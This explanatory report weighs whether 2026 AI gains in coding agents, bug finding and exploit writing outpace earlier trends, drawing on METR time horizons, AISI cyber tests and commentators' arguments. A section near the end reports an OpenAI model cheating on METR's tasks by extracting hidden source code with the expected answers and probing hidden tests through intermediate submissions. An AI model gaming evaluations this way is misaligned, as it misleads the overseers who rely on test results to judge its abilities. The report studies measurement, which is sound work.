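# Is AI progress in coding agents, exploit writing and bug finding running ahead of its earlier trend?

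## What is claimed and how it is measured

People who track AI progress usually fit a curve to the scores of past models and compare new models with it. In 2026, several new models scored well above the curve in three related skills, which are completing long programming jobs, finding flaws in software, and writing programs that exploit those flaws. The question is whether progress in these skills has really sped up, or whether the tests or the money spent on running the models only make it look that way.

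The claim that progress has sped up comes largely from British government testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates new models, often before their release, estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could finish was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either estimate predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, left open whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. By December, two newer OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated company network, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The institute saw no evidence that "this acceleration" would slow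 down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A post that month from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), instead used a phrase that strictly means a single jump rather than a continuing acceleration.

### The kinds of work

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results until it judges the task done, whereas a plain chatbot stops after answering. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's own agent, divides the work into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a "like" button. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the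 tests and returns something that should work. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again.

The model only produces text. Software called the harness or scaffold runs the commands in that text and feeds the output back to the model. OpenAI's Codex works this way, and Bolin (2026) treats this loop as the program's core logic in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

A lot depends on what an agent does after a step goes wrong. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has some evidence on this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures the agent had simply kept repeating an action that did not work. With o1 that happened twice. (Giving up too early went the other way, from 8 to 16, though o1 was failing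 at harder tasks by then.)

Terminal use means typing commands to a computer and reading the text it returns. For example, one command can rename four hundred photos by date. Computer use means working through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, such as opening an online calendar and dragging a dentist's appointment from Thursday to Friday. Even a trivial task of this kind is a different problem for a model, because it has to find the right button in a picture instead of reading exact text.

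Bug finding, or vulnerability discovery, means locating a flaw in software that someone could abuse. Exploit writing means building an input or program that uses a known flaw to cause unauthorised behaviour. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit, so skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at the other. Some tests still combine the two. The tasks behind AISI's doubling times require a model to identify a weakness and exploit it, so a rise in that series does not by itself show which skill improved.

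### The time horizon

Most of the debate uses the time horizon, a measure that Kwa and his colleagues at METR introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. They chose human working time because they wanted a unit that would outlast any single test.

Task length is measured by timing people. The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest examples take a few seconds (identifying which of four files is a shell script), a middling one takes 56 minutes (writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples), and the longest take many hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful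 attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give. Where there were no usable timings, an expert estimated the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged set rely on such estimates.

Next the model attempts every task, about eight times each in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes does not count.

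The researchers then fit a curve to the successes and failures against the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an h of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real models are close to this, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

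A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, not to how long the model works. Nor does it mean that the model can do half of whatever a professional does in that time. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in the institute's set. The figure depends on each of those conditions. Without the token cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

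A model at its 50% horizon mostly has some tasks it can do and some it cannot, rather than an even chance of success on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and found that 83% of these sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected under METR's simpler assumptions.

A model's measured horizon also depends on which people are timed. When METR timed people on its own internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A "one hour" horizon could be several hours or a few minutes if different people were timed. But this kind of error mostly shifts all the models' horizons together, as does a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for its length. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any one model.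 That is somewhat reassuring here because the dispute is about slopes, but less so when the evidence for a new slope consists of two or three models.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore gained much less ability than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look identical on the chart. This flat stretch makes the older part of the trend line a poorer guide to how fast ability was growing then. It cannot explain a rise in 2026, because the leading models of that year have horizons of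 hours, well past the flat stretch. Nobody knows whether the steady relationship will hold for tasks longer than the present ones.

The method also needs tasks that the model fails. It estimates the horizon from the task length at which success gives way to failure, so if a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and AISI's longest take 12.

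### The capabilities index

The other measure is a capabilities index, which gives each model one score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It doesn't use how long tasks take people. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

No model has taken every test, and old tests become useless once every new model scores near the maximum. The index gets round this through overlap. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test and scored 50% and 73%, while B and a newer model C both took a hard test and scored 27% and 50%. A and C have no test in common, but B connects them. The statistical model behind the index, item response theory, comes from the study of human exams and uses the same S-shaped curve as before:

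expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Each model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope a, which sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If both tests have a slope of 1, model B is one unit above model A and C is one unit above B, so C is two units above A. With many models and tests, a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this method for a related index of mathematics tests, then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI.

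Those two numbers are set by convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Gains in points per year can be compared, but ratios between scores have no meaning, so a score of 150 is not 15% better than 130. Comparing yearly gains also relies on the convenient assumption that the S-curve has the same basic shape for every test, which is probably not quite true.

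As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes it harder to interpret. Because a general index averages over many skills, a leap in exploit writing alone might hardly move it. A hacking measure could therefore rise sharply while the index stays on its earlier trend, and both could be accurate.

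### The arithmetic of a trend

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the usual way to write that is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis this is a straight line, and a shorter D makes it steeper. In one year the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D), with D in months. A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year. At 4.7 months it is about 5.9 times, and at 4 months it is 8 times. Small-looking changes in D add up fast: over two years, a one-hour horizon becomes 8 hours on the first of these lines and 64 hours on the last.

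A model that lands above the line has reached a level that the line did not predict until later. How much later is

months ahead = D × log₂(observed / expected)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the expected and observed horizons, and each doubling takes D months. If a model's horizon is four times the expected one, it is two doublings ahead, which is 9.4 months on a trend line with D of 4.7 months and 16 months on one with D of 8 months. A lead in months therefore means little without the trend line used to calculate it.

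### Four readings of a high point

If that model, at four times the 4.7-month line, had just come out, its score alone could not show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what they predict for later models.

The model's lead over the trend may be noise. The tasks may have happened to suit the model, or there may have been too few long tasks to estimate its time horizon precisely (AISI's set has six tasks of eight hours or more). If so, better measurement would move the model's point back towards the trend line, later models would also fall on the line, and the 9.4-month lead would disappear.

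A one-time jump is a real gain followed by a return to the old pace. A year later, the best model is still at four times the value the old trend predicts, which puts it 9.4 months ahead. If the trend itself becomes faster, the lead grows. For example, if the doubling time drops from 4.7 months to 3, the lead grows by about 0.57 months every calendar month (4.7/3 − 1), going from 9.4 to about 16 months after a year.

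The growth rate can also keep rising, so that one doubling takes 4.7 months, the next 4, and the next perhaps 3.4. On the logarithmic chart, the line curves upwards for as long as this continues. In the extreme case, a hyperbola, it reaches infinity on a finite date. Over a few releases, a rising growth rate is very hard to distinguish from a faster trend with a constant doubling time.

Modest changes in the growth rate are hard to detect. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. That puts the faster trend about a third higher, or two months ahead, which is less than the uncertainty on a single model's horizon.

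A jump and a faster trend can also occur together, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests this has happened once already. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier part of four data series and checked how well each predicted later models, mainly those from the following six months. On three of the series (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and the mathematics index), two separate lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fourth series, an index from a coding test called WeirdML that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted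 it best, but the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

### Which earlier trend?

Epoch AI dates its break in the trend to 2024, so anyone who asks in 2026 whether progress is "ahead of the previous trend" has to decide whether that means the trend before the break or after it.

The choice of starting year makes a big difference to the trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives two doubling times from that study, 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024. The following are some of the trend lines that a new model might have to beat.

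| Line | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× | The Decoder, on Lyptus Research |
| Hacking tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× | AISI |
| Software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× | Kwa and colleagues |
| Hacking tasks, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | The Decoder, on Lyptus Research |
| Hacking tasks, from late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9× | AISI |

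Almost any strong model of the past two years is ahead of a trend line that starts in 2019, but this mostly reflects the arrival of reasoning models. A trend line that starts in 2024 is a harder test and more relevant to 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 attracted attention because they were also ahead of AISI's version of the 2024 line.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks, using 2024 models, and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming fixes. The success threshold can also affect the result. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip sees two distinct trends in METR's 50% horizons, with doubling times of about 7 and then 3.5 months, but finds the 80% version more ambiguous. METR's *Notes* lists an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that looks for an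 acceleration in public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, rather than in test scores.

Frequent small upgrades can make a company's progress look faster than the same improvement released all at once. Epoch AI prepared its data in four different ways, partly to guard against this, and its main conclusions held in all four. The same model name can also refer to versions that perform differently. AISI got stronger results from a later checkpoint (a version saved further on in training) of Mythos Preview than from the one it first tested.

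How far Mythos Preview is ahead of the earlier trend depends heavily on the measure. On AISI's hacking tasks, it was far above a trend that was already doubling every 4.7 months. On METR's software tasks, AISI calculates from the 80% horizons that adding the model to the data shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.

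## Three answers to the question

People who accept the same scores interpret them in three ways. Some think progress has moved to a faster trend. Others think it jumped once, around the time of Mythos Preview, then continued at the old rate. A third group thinks the charts overstate progress, because the tests favour work that suits AI and because spending grew along with the scores.

### A new and faster trend

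AISI adopted this view over about a year. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised the institute's estimate of an eight-month doubling time. On 15 April 2026, shortly after the first tests of Mythos Preview, ministers wrote to British businesses about the threat. By then the official figure was roughly four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. AISI's February estimate was slightly longer, at 4.7 months, and stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

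In May, AISI left open whether the trend had changed. It also said its evidence could not show how the pace would develop or when AI would reach a given level of ability.

The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the rest of the year and the models kept beating them. AISI had forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

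AISI's December statement that it saw no evidence of a slowdown is a clear change from May, though it is still weaker than a forecast that the acceleration will continue. The institute's case goes roughly like this:

1. The estimated doubling time for hacking tasks was already falling before Mythos Preview.
2. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from two different companies, then beat even the faster trend.
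3. Before April, no public model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later and solved the much harder Zero Energy.
4. The models beat AISI's forecasts even after AISI had raised them.
5. There is no evidence so far of a slowdown.

Therefore, AI's hacking ability is growing faster than it used to, and governments and businesses should prepare for that to continue.

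On the same day, the NCSC published a companion statement by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he called the result a significant step up and thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach a similar level during 2027. That estimate relies on AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones.

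Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he did not claim that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that the test showed a model could evade a capable security team. His advice doesn't strictly depend on a faster trend, since one large jump would also make those analyses outdated.

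A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Mythos Preview "should not be treated as an isolated breakthrough". It cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a bug-finding system from 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese company. If several developers have similar tools, the ability will probably spread. But this doesn't show whether progress is now faster, because several companies could make the same one-time jump at about the same time.

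Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a broader claim. He thinks AI progress in general has sped up, and that AI's own contribution to AI research is a large part of the reason. He set this out in November 2026, in a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated with wide uncertainty that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. His argument is roughly:

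1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.
2. Most of the extra speed probably comes from researchers' use of AI.
3. Better models will speed up that research further.
4. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop this in the next year.

Therefore, progress will probably keep getting faster unless companies or governments step in to slow it.

The third premise is that the growth rate keeps rising, rather than settling at a faster pace. Zvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a continuing loop, possibly less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated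 by the end of that year.

If progress has sped up, the next models should exceed the old trend by growing margins. The strongest evidence against this would be several leading models in a row whose margin stayed the same or shrank, on tests hard enough that the models still failed some tasks. It would also count against Zvi's version if Anthropic's rate of improvement fell back while its researchers used AI more and more.

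### A one-time jump

The clearest statement of this view comes from someone who rejects it. Zvi wrote that people who look only at public models can argue that there was a step at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate. He was always sceptical of this but thought it "a valid claim" until data on Anthropic's internal models came out. The argument is:

1. Before Mythos Preview, public models were improving at a steady rate.
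2. Mythos Preview was well above the level that this rate predicted.
3. Since then, public models have improved at about the old rate, from a higher starting point.
4. If the trend were faster, they would have moved further and further ahead of the old line.

Therefore, progress is ahead of the earlier trend by a fixed amount.

Some commentators doubt that there was much of a jump. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about large language models, described Mythos Preview as "not actually far off trend". His claim differs from the jump argument because it implies that there is no large jump to explain. Fox, who writes as foxphilip, judged in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the model's gains across many kinds of work were "at least in line with the historical trend", which leaves room for faster progress.

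The model could still be harmful. Fox argues that even an advance that is "on trend" shows how steep the trend is. He also describes a "threshold effect", in which the risk from AI hacking grew for years while many people dismissed it as a matter of benchmarks, until a model became good enough to make the danger obvious.

A gradual rise in the success rate per step over several releases can produce a large jump in the share of attacks that models complete. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose every step is equally hard, success at one does not affect the others, and a single failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time.

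The case for a one-time jump also depends on leaving out the models that companies use internally but have not released. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since outsiders can test public models more easily and don't have to rely on a company's own scores. But a steady rate among public models would show only how fast the public's tools are improving, and the companies' internal progress could be faster.

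If there was a one-time jump, new public models should stay about as many months ahead of the old trend as Mythos Preview was. Another large jump soon afterwards would count against this view, because if every second or third release is exceptional, the trend itself is faster. Supporters of this view would therefore need to show that GPT-6 Astra is about where the old rate of progress, starting from Mythos Preview, would have put it. Solving Zero Energy does not directly show whether it is, because a completed network attack can't be automatically converted into months of progress. In May, AISI had only two simulated networks, so it was calculating time horizons only from its separate set of shorter tasks.

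### An exaggerated rise

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, made the case for this view in November 2026. He accepts that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about success on a benchmark. His complaint is that people use them to draw conclusions about real work, especially about how soon AI will take over AI research. His argument is:

1. Most benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure.
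2. This favours clear, self-contained tasks over the messier work that people do in their jobs.
3. At OpenAI and Google, the real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time take people minutes, far less than the benchmark trends would suggest.
4. The gap between the benchmark trends and OpenAI's real work grew between June and October 2026.
5. Higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration.

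Therefore, the charts exaggerate both how much AI can do at work and how quickly it is improving.

The fourth premise is especially important for pace. If real tasks were always a hundred times shorter than benchmark tasks, both would still grow at the same rate. Naam himself points out that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in a little over two years. Real work is improving more slowly than the charts suggest only if the gap keeps widening.

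For the fifth premise, Naam relies on the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI's help with research. He adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is catching up can improve very quickly even if the best available models are improving no faster than before.

Spending can raise scores in two ways. Companies can spend more on developing a model, which may make it more capable. Such a gain is real, but the pace of progress may depend on budgets continuing to grow. Testers can also spend more on running the same model by giving it a larger token budget, which may raise its score even though the model hasn't changed.

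The effect of better models is hard to separate from the effect of larger token budgets. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack, 40 times the limit on its timed tasks, and thinks an even larger budget would probably improve the results. It also found that newer models benefit more from large budgets. A new model may be better partly because it can use tokens that an older one would waste, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to larger budgets.

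On this view, the next models should keep improving on tests that a program can mark, while the results companies record on real work improve more slowly. The gains should look smaller when old and new models are run on the same budget per task. Progress should also slow if companies increase their spending less quickly.

Naam's argument would be much weaker if the length of real tasks that AI can complete began to grow as fast as the benchmark horizons, because that would suggest today's gap between the two is mostly a delay. If older models still failed at the new tasks with the same token budget as newer ones, larger budgets could not fully explain the higher scores. Spending on development could still explain why the newer models were better.

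Some of this is compatible with a faster trend. AI's scores on hacking tests could be rising faster than before while its usefulness in most offices improves slowly. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact. Naam's evidence is about work inside AI companies, mainly research, so it doesn't directly show whether real hacking is improving faster or slower than AISI's tests suggest.

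### The points in dispute

These views disagree on five main points:

1. Whether the rate of progress has changed in each kind of work. AISI's claim is about hacking, while Zvi's is about AI in general. A faster trend in exploit writing would not show that computer use had also sped up.

2. How much of the rise comes from skill and how much from spending. This depends partly on how old and new models compare with the same budget, and partly on what caused any improvement in the models themselves.

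3. How much one release can show. Mythos Preview's own score fits both a faster trend and a single jump.

4. Whether better test results carry over to real work. Naam thinks the gap is widening. Haigh thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some real company networks, even though the tests leave out much of what a good security team would do.

5. Whether the pace can last. Zvi expects AI's help with research to keep speeding it up, whereas Naam's case gives more weight to spending, which may not keep growing at the same rate. AISI has said only that it sees no evidence of a slowdown in hacking ability.

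## Coding agents and terminal use

Among the skills in dispute, software work has been measured the longest, so a change of pace should be easiest to see there. METR's time-horizon series goes back to models from 2019. The agents tested run commands and read the results, so the series covers terminal use as well as programming.

### METR's series

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the original test set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so the trend became steeper even though the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days on the original set to 89 days on the expanded one.

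The table below gives some of the main points in the series. The first four come from METR's January release, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), and the last comes from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
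| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimates in the last two rows, which suggest a sharp acceleration, are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a true horizon of 12 hours would mean that the horizon doubled in about two months. A horizon of 66 hours would mean it doubled every three weeks, and 5 hours would mean no progress. David Rein of METR stressed that its staff mean it when they call the result "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

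The noise comes from a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated only a month after its release. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The model could be slightly or far above that level.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher suspects that agents' real time horizons are well above the measured ones. The researcher points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. However, these jobs were unusually well specified, so they may overstate the agents' general ability. The researcher also doubts that METR can write new software tasks of a similar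 kind that are hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

The choice between 50% and 80% success also matters more than usual for some of these models. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between the two horizons is nearly 11, compared with four to six for earlier models. It corresponds to a β of about 0.6 in the horizon formula, which is a very flat curve. Opus 4.5 could do some tasks that take people most of a day, but it failed at a fair number of half-hour ones.

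### The choice of starting date

METR gets three different doubling times from the same January data, depending on the starting year. Counting from 2019, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days, which is growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Counting from 2023, it doubled about every 131 days (a factor of 6.9 a year), and from 2024, about every 89 days (a factor of 17 a year).

A straight line through the whole series averages the slow years with the fast ones. If growth sped up partway through, a line that starts later will be steeper, because it leaves out more of the slow period. It also leaves out most of the data, which is a drawback. METR's first report suggested that horizons might be doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR time horizons*, a forum post on the January release, points out that this estimate rested on only six models and was quite speculative.

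With so few data points, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends heavily on which models are compared. It is about six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but less than four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend also depends on the trend's starting date. It came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 196-day line predicts a horizon of about 9 hours by then, the 131-day line 11 hours, and the 89-day line a little over 15. A horizon of 16 hours is almost double the first prediction but barely above the third. This check is rough, because a proper trend line would not pass exactly through Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview's true horizon may be much longer than 16 hours. Still, METR's lower bound gives no reason to think that software progress had become faster than it had been since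 2024.

### The human times

Critics have found several faults in how METR measures human working time. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. A review on the blog emptysqua.re of the original paper, which is by Kwa and colleagues, notes that METR bases a task's length only on the people who persisted and succeeded. People also had an eight-hour limit, whereas the models had none.

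ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The post's author instead carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, including the tasks that no person had completed and for which METR relied on an estimate. (AI wrote practically all of the code for this check, so it deserves some caution.)

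Individual horizons were fairly uncertain. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because such errors mostly shift all the horizons together.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short for an ordinary professional, because skilled people finish sooner. This would lower the measured horizons of recent models and hardly affect those of early ones, so the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

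Witkin also objects that METR's tasks differ from real work, an objection that is harder to answer with statistics. The tasks don't involve working with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a mistake. METR acknowledges these differences and notes in its tracker that models score lower when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Witkin concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That may be right, but whether models are improving faster at METR's tasks is a separate question. The objection matters for the overall pace of progress only if models are improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy work, which the existing tasks cannot show.

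### A fitting mistake and a cheating model

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR found in its curve-fitting in March 2026. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until early March it had instead used a penalised regression, which adds an extra term to the calculation. Statisticians often add such a term to stop a curve from following noise too closely, but METR had included it unintentionally.

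A penalty of this kind normally flattens the fitted curve, which matters most for strong models. Suppose a model succeeds 75% of the time at half-hour tasks. With a β of 1, its success rate falls to 50% at 90 minutes. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the rate falls to 50% at 102 minutes, so the model's horizon is 13% longer even though it solves no more tasks. For a weak model that fails most tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon.

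The correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. On a trend that doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about four weeks of progress. The mistake therefore exaggerated the recent rise but was far too small to have caused it.

Cheating was a more serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard harness, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating from this model than from any public model it had tested before. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

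The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR detects and scores cheating attempts. METR could count them as failures, leave them out, or accept them as successes, and the results can be far apart. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 8 hours | 50% horizon, if β is 1 |
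|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 5.3 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 10.7 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | 18.7 hours |

The highest value is three and a half times the lowest, and the difference is entirely due to the scoring rule. On a trend that doubles every 89 days, it equals more than five months of progress.

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving it out can make the remaining tasks unrepresentative, for instance if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting it as a success measures something other than programming skill. METR also thinks the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the choice of rule will change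 the slope of the trend as well as the latest point.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published its next big update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It covers public models and skills that matter for AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. The earlier chart had shown a doubling about every four months. Press reports put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that is right, METR's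 results suggest that public models were still improving fast in late 2026, with a doubling time between its January estimates of 131 and 89 days.

The longer tasks deal with the ceiling that made Mythos Preview hard to place, but they bring a new source of error. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same job is expensive, so the lengths of such tasks are usually estimated. An error that affected all task lengths by the same factor would cancel out, but an error in these estimates doesn't, because only the newest models have horizons long enough for these tasks to matter. If the estimates were all double the true lengths, the newest models would appear one doubling further along than they are, while GPT-4 would stay where it was. Over two years, a true doubling time of 129 days would then look like 110 days.

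An hour of human time may also mean something different for tasks this long. A long task could be hard because each part is hard or because it has many easy parts, and the data that Nguyen and Fithian used stop well short of tasks that take weeks.

METR also tested work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used similar material when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. One of the five tasks in that test used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, and another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

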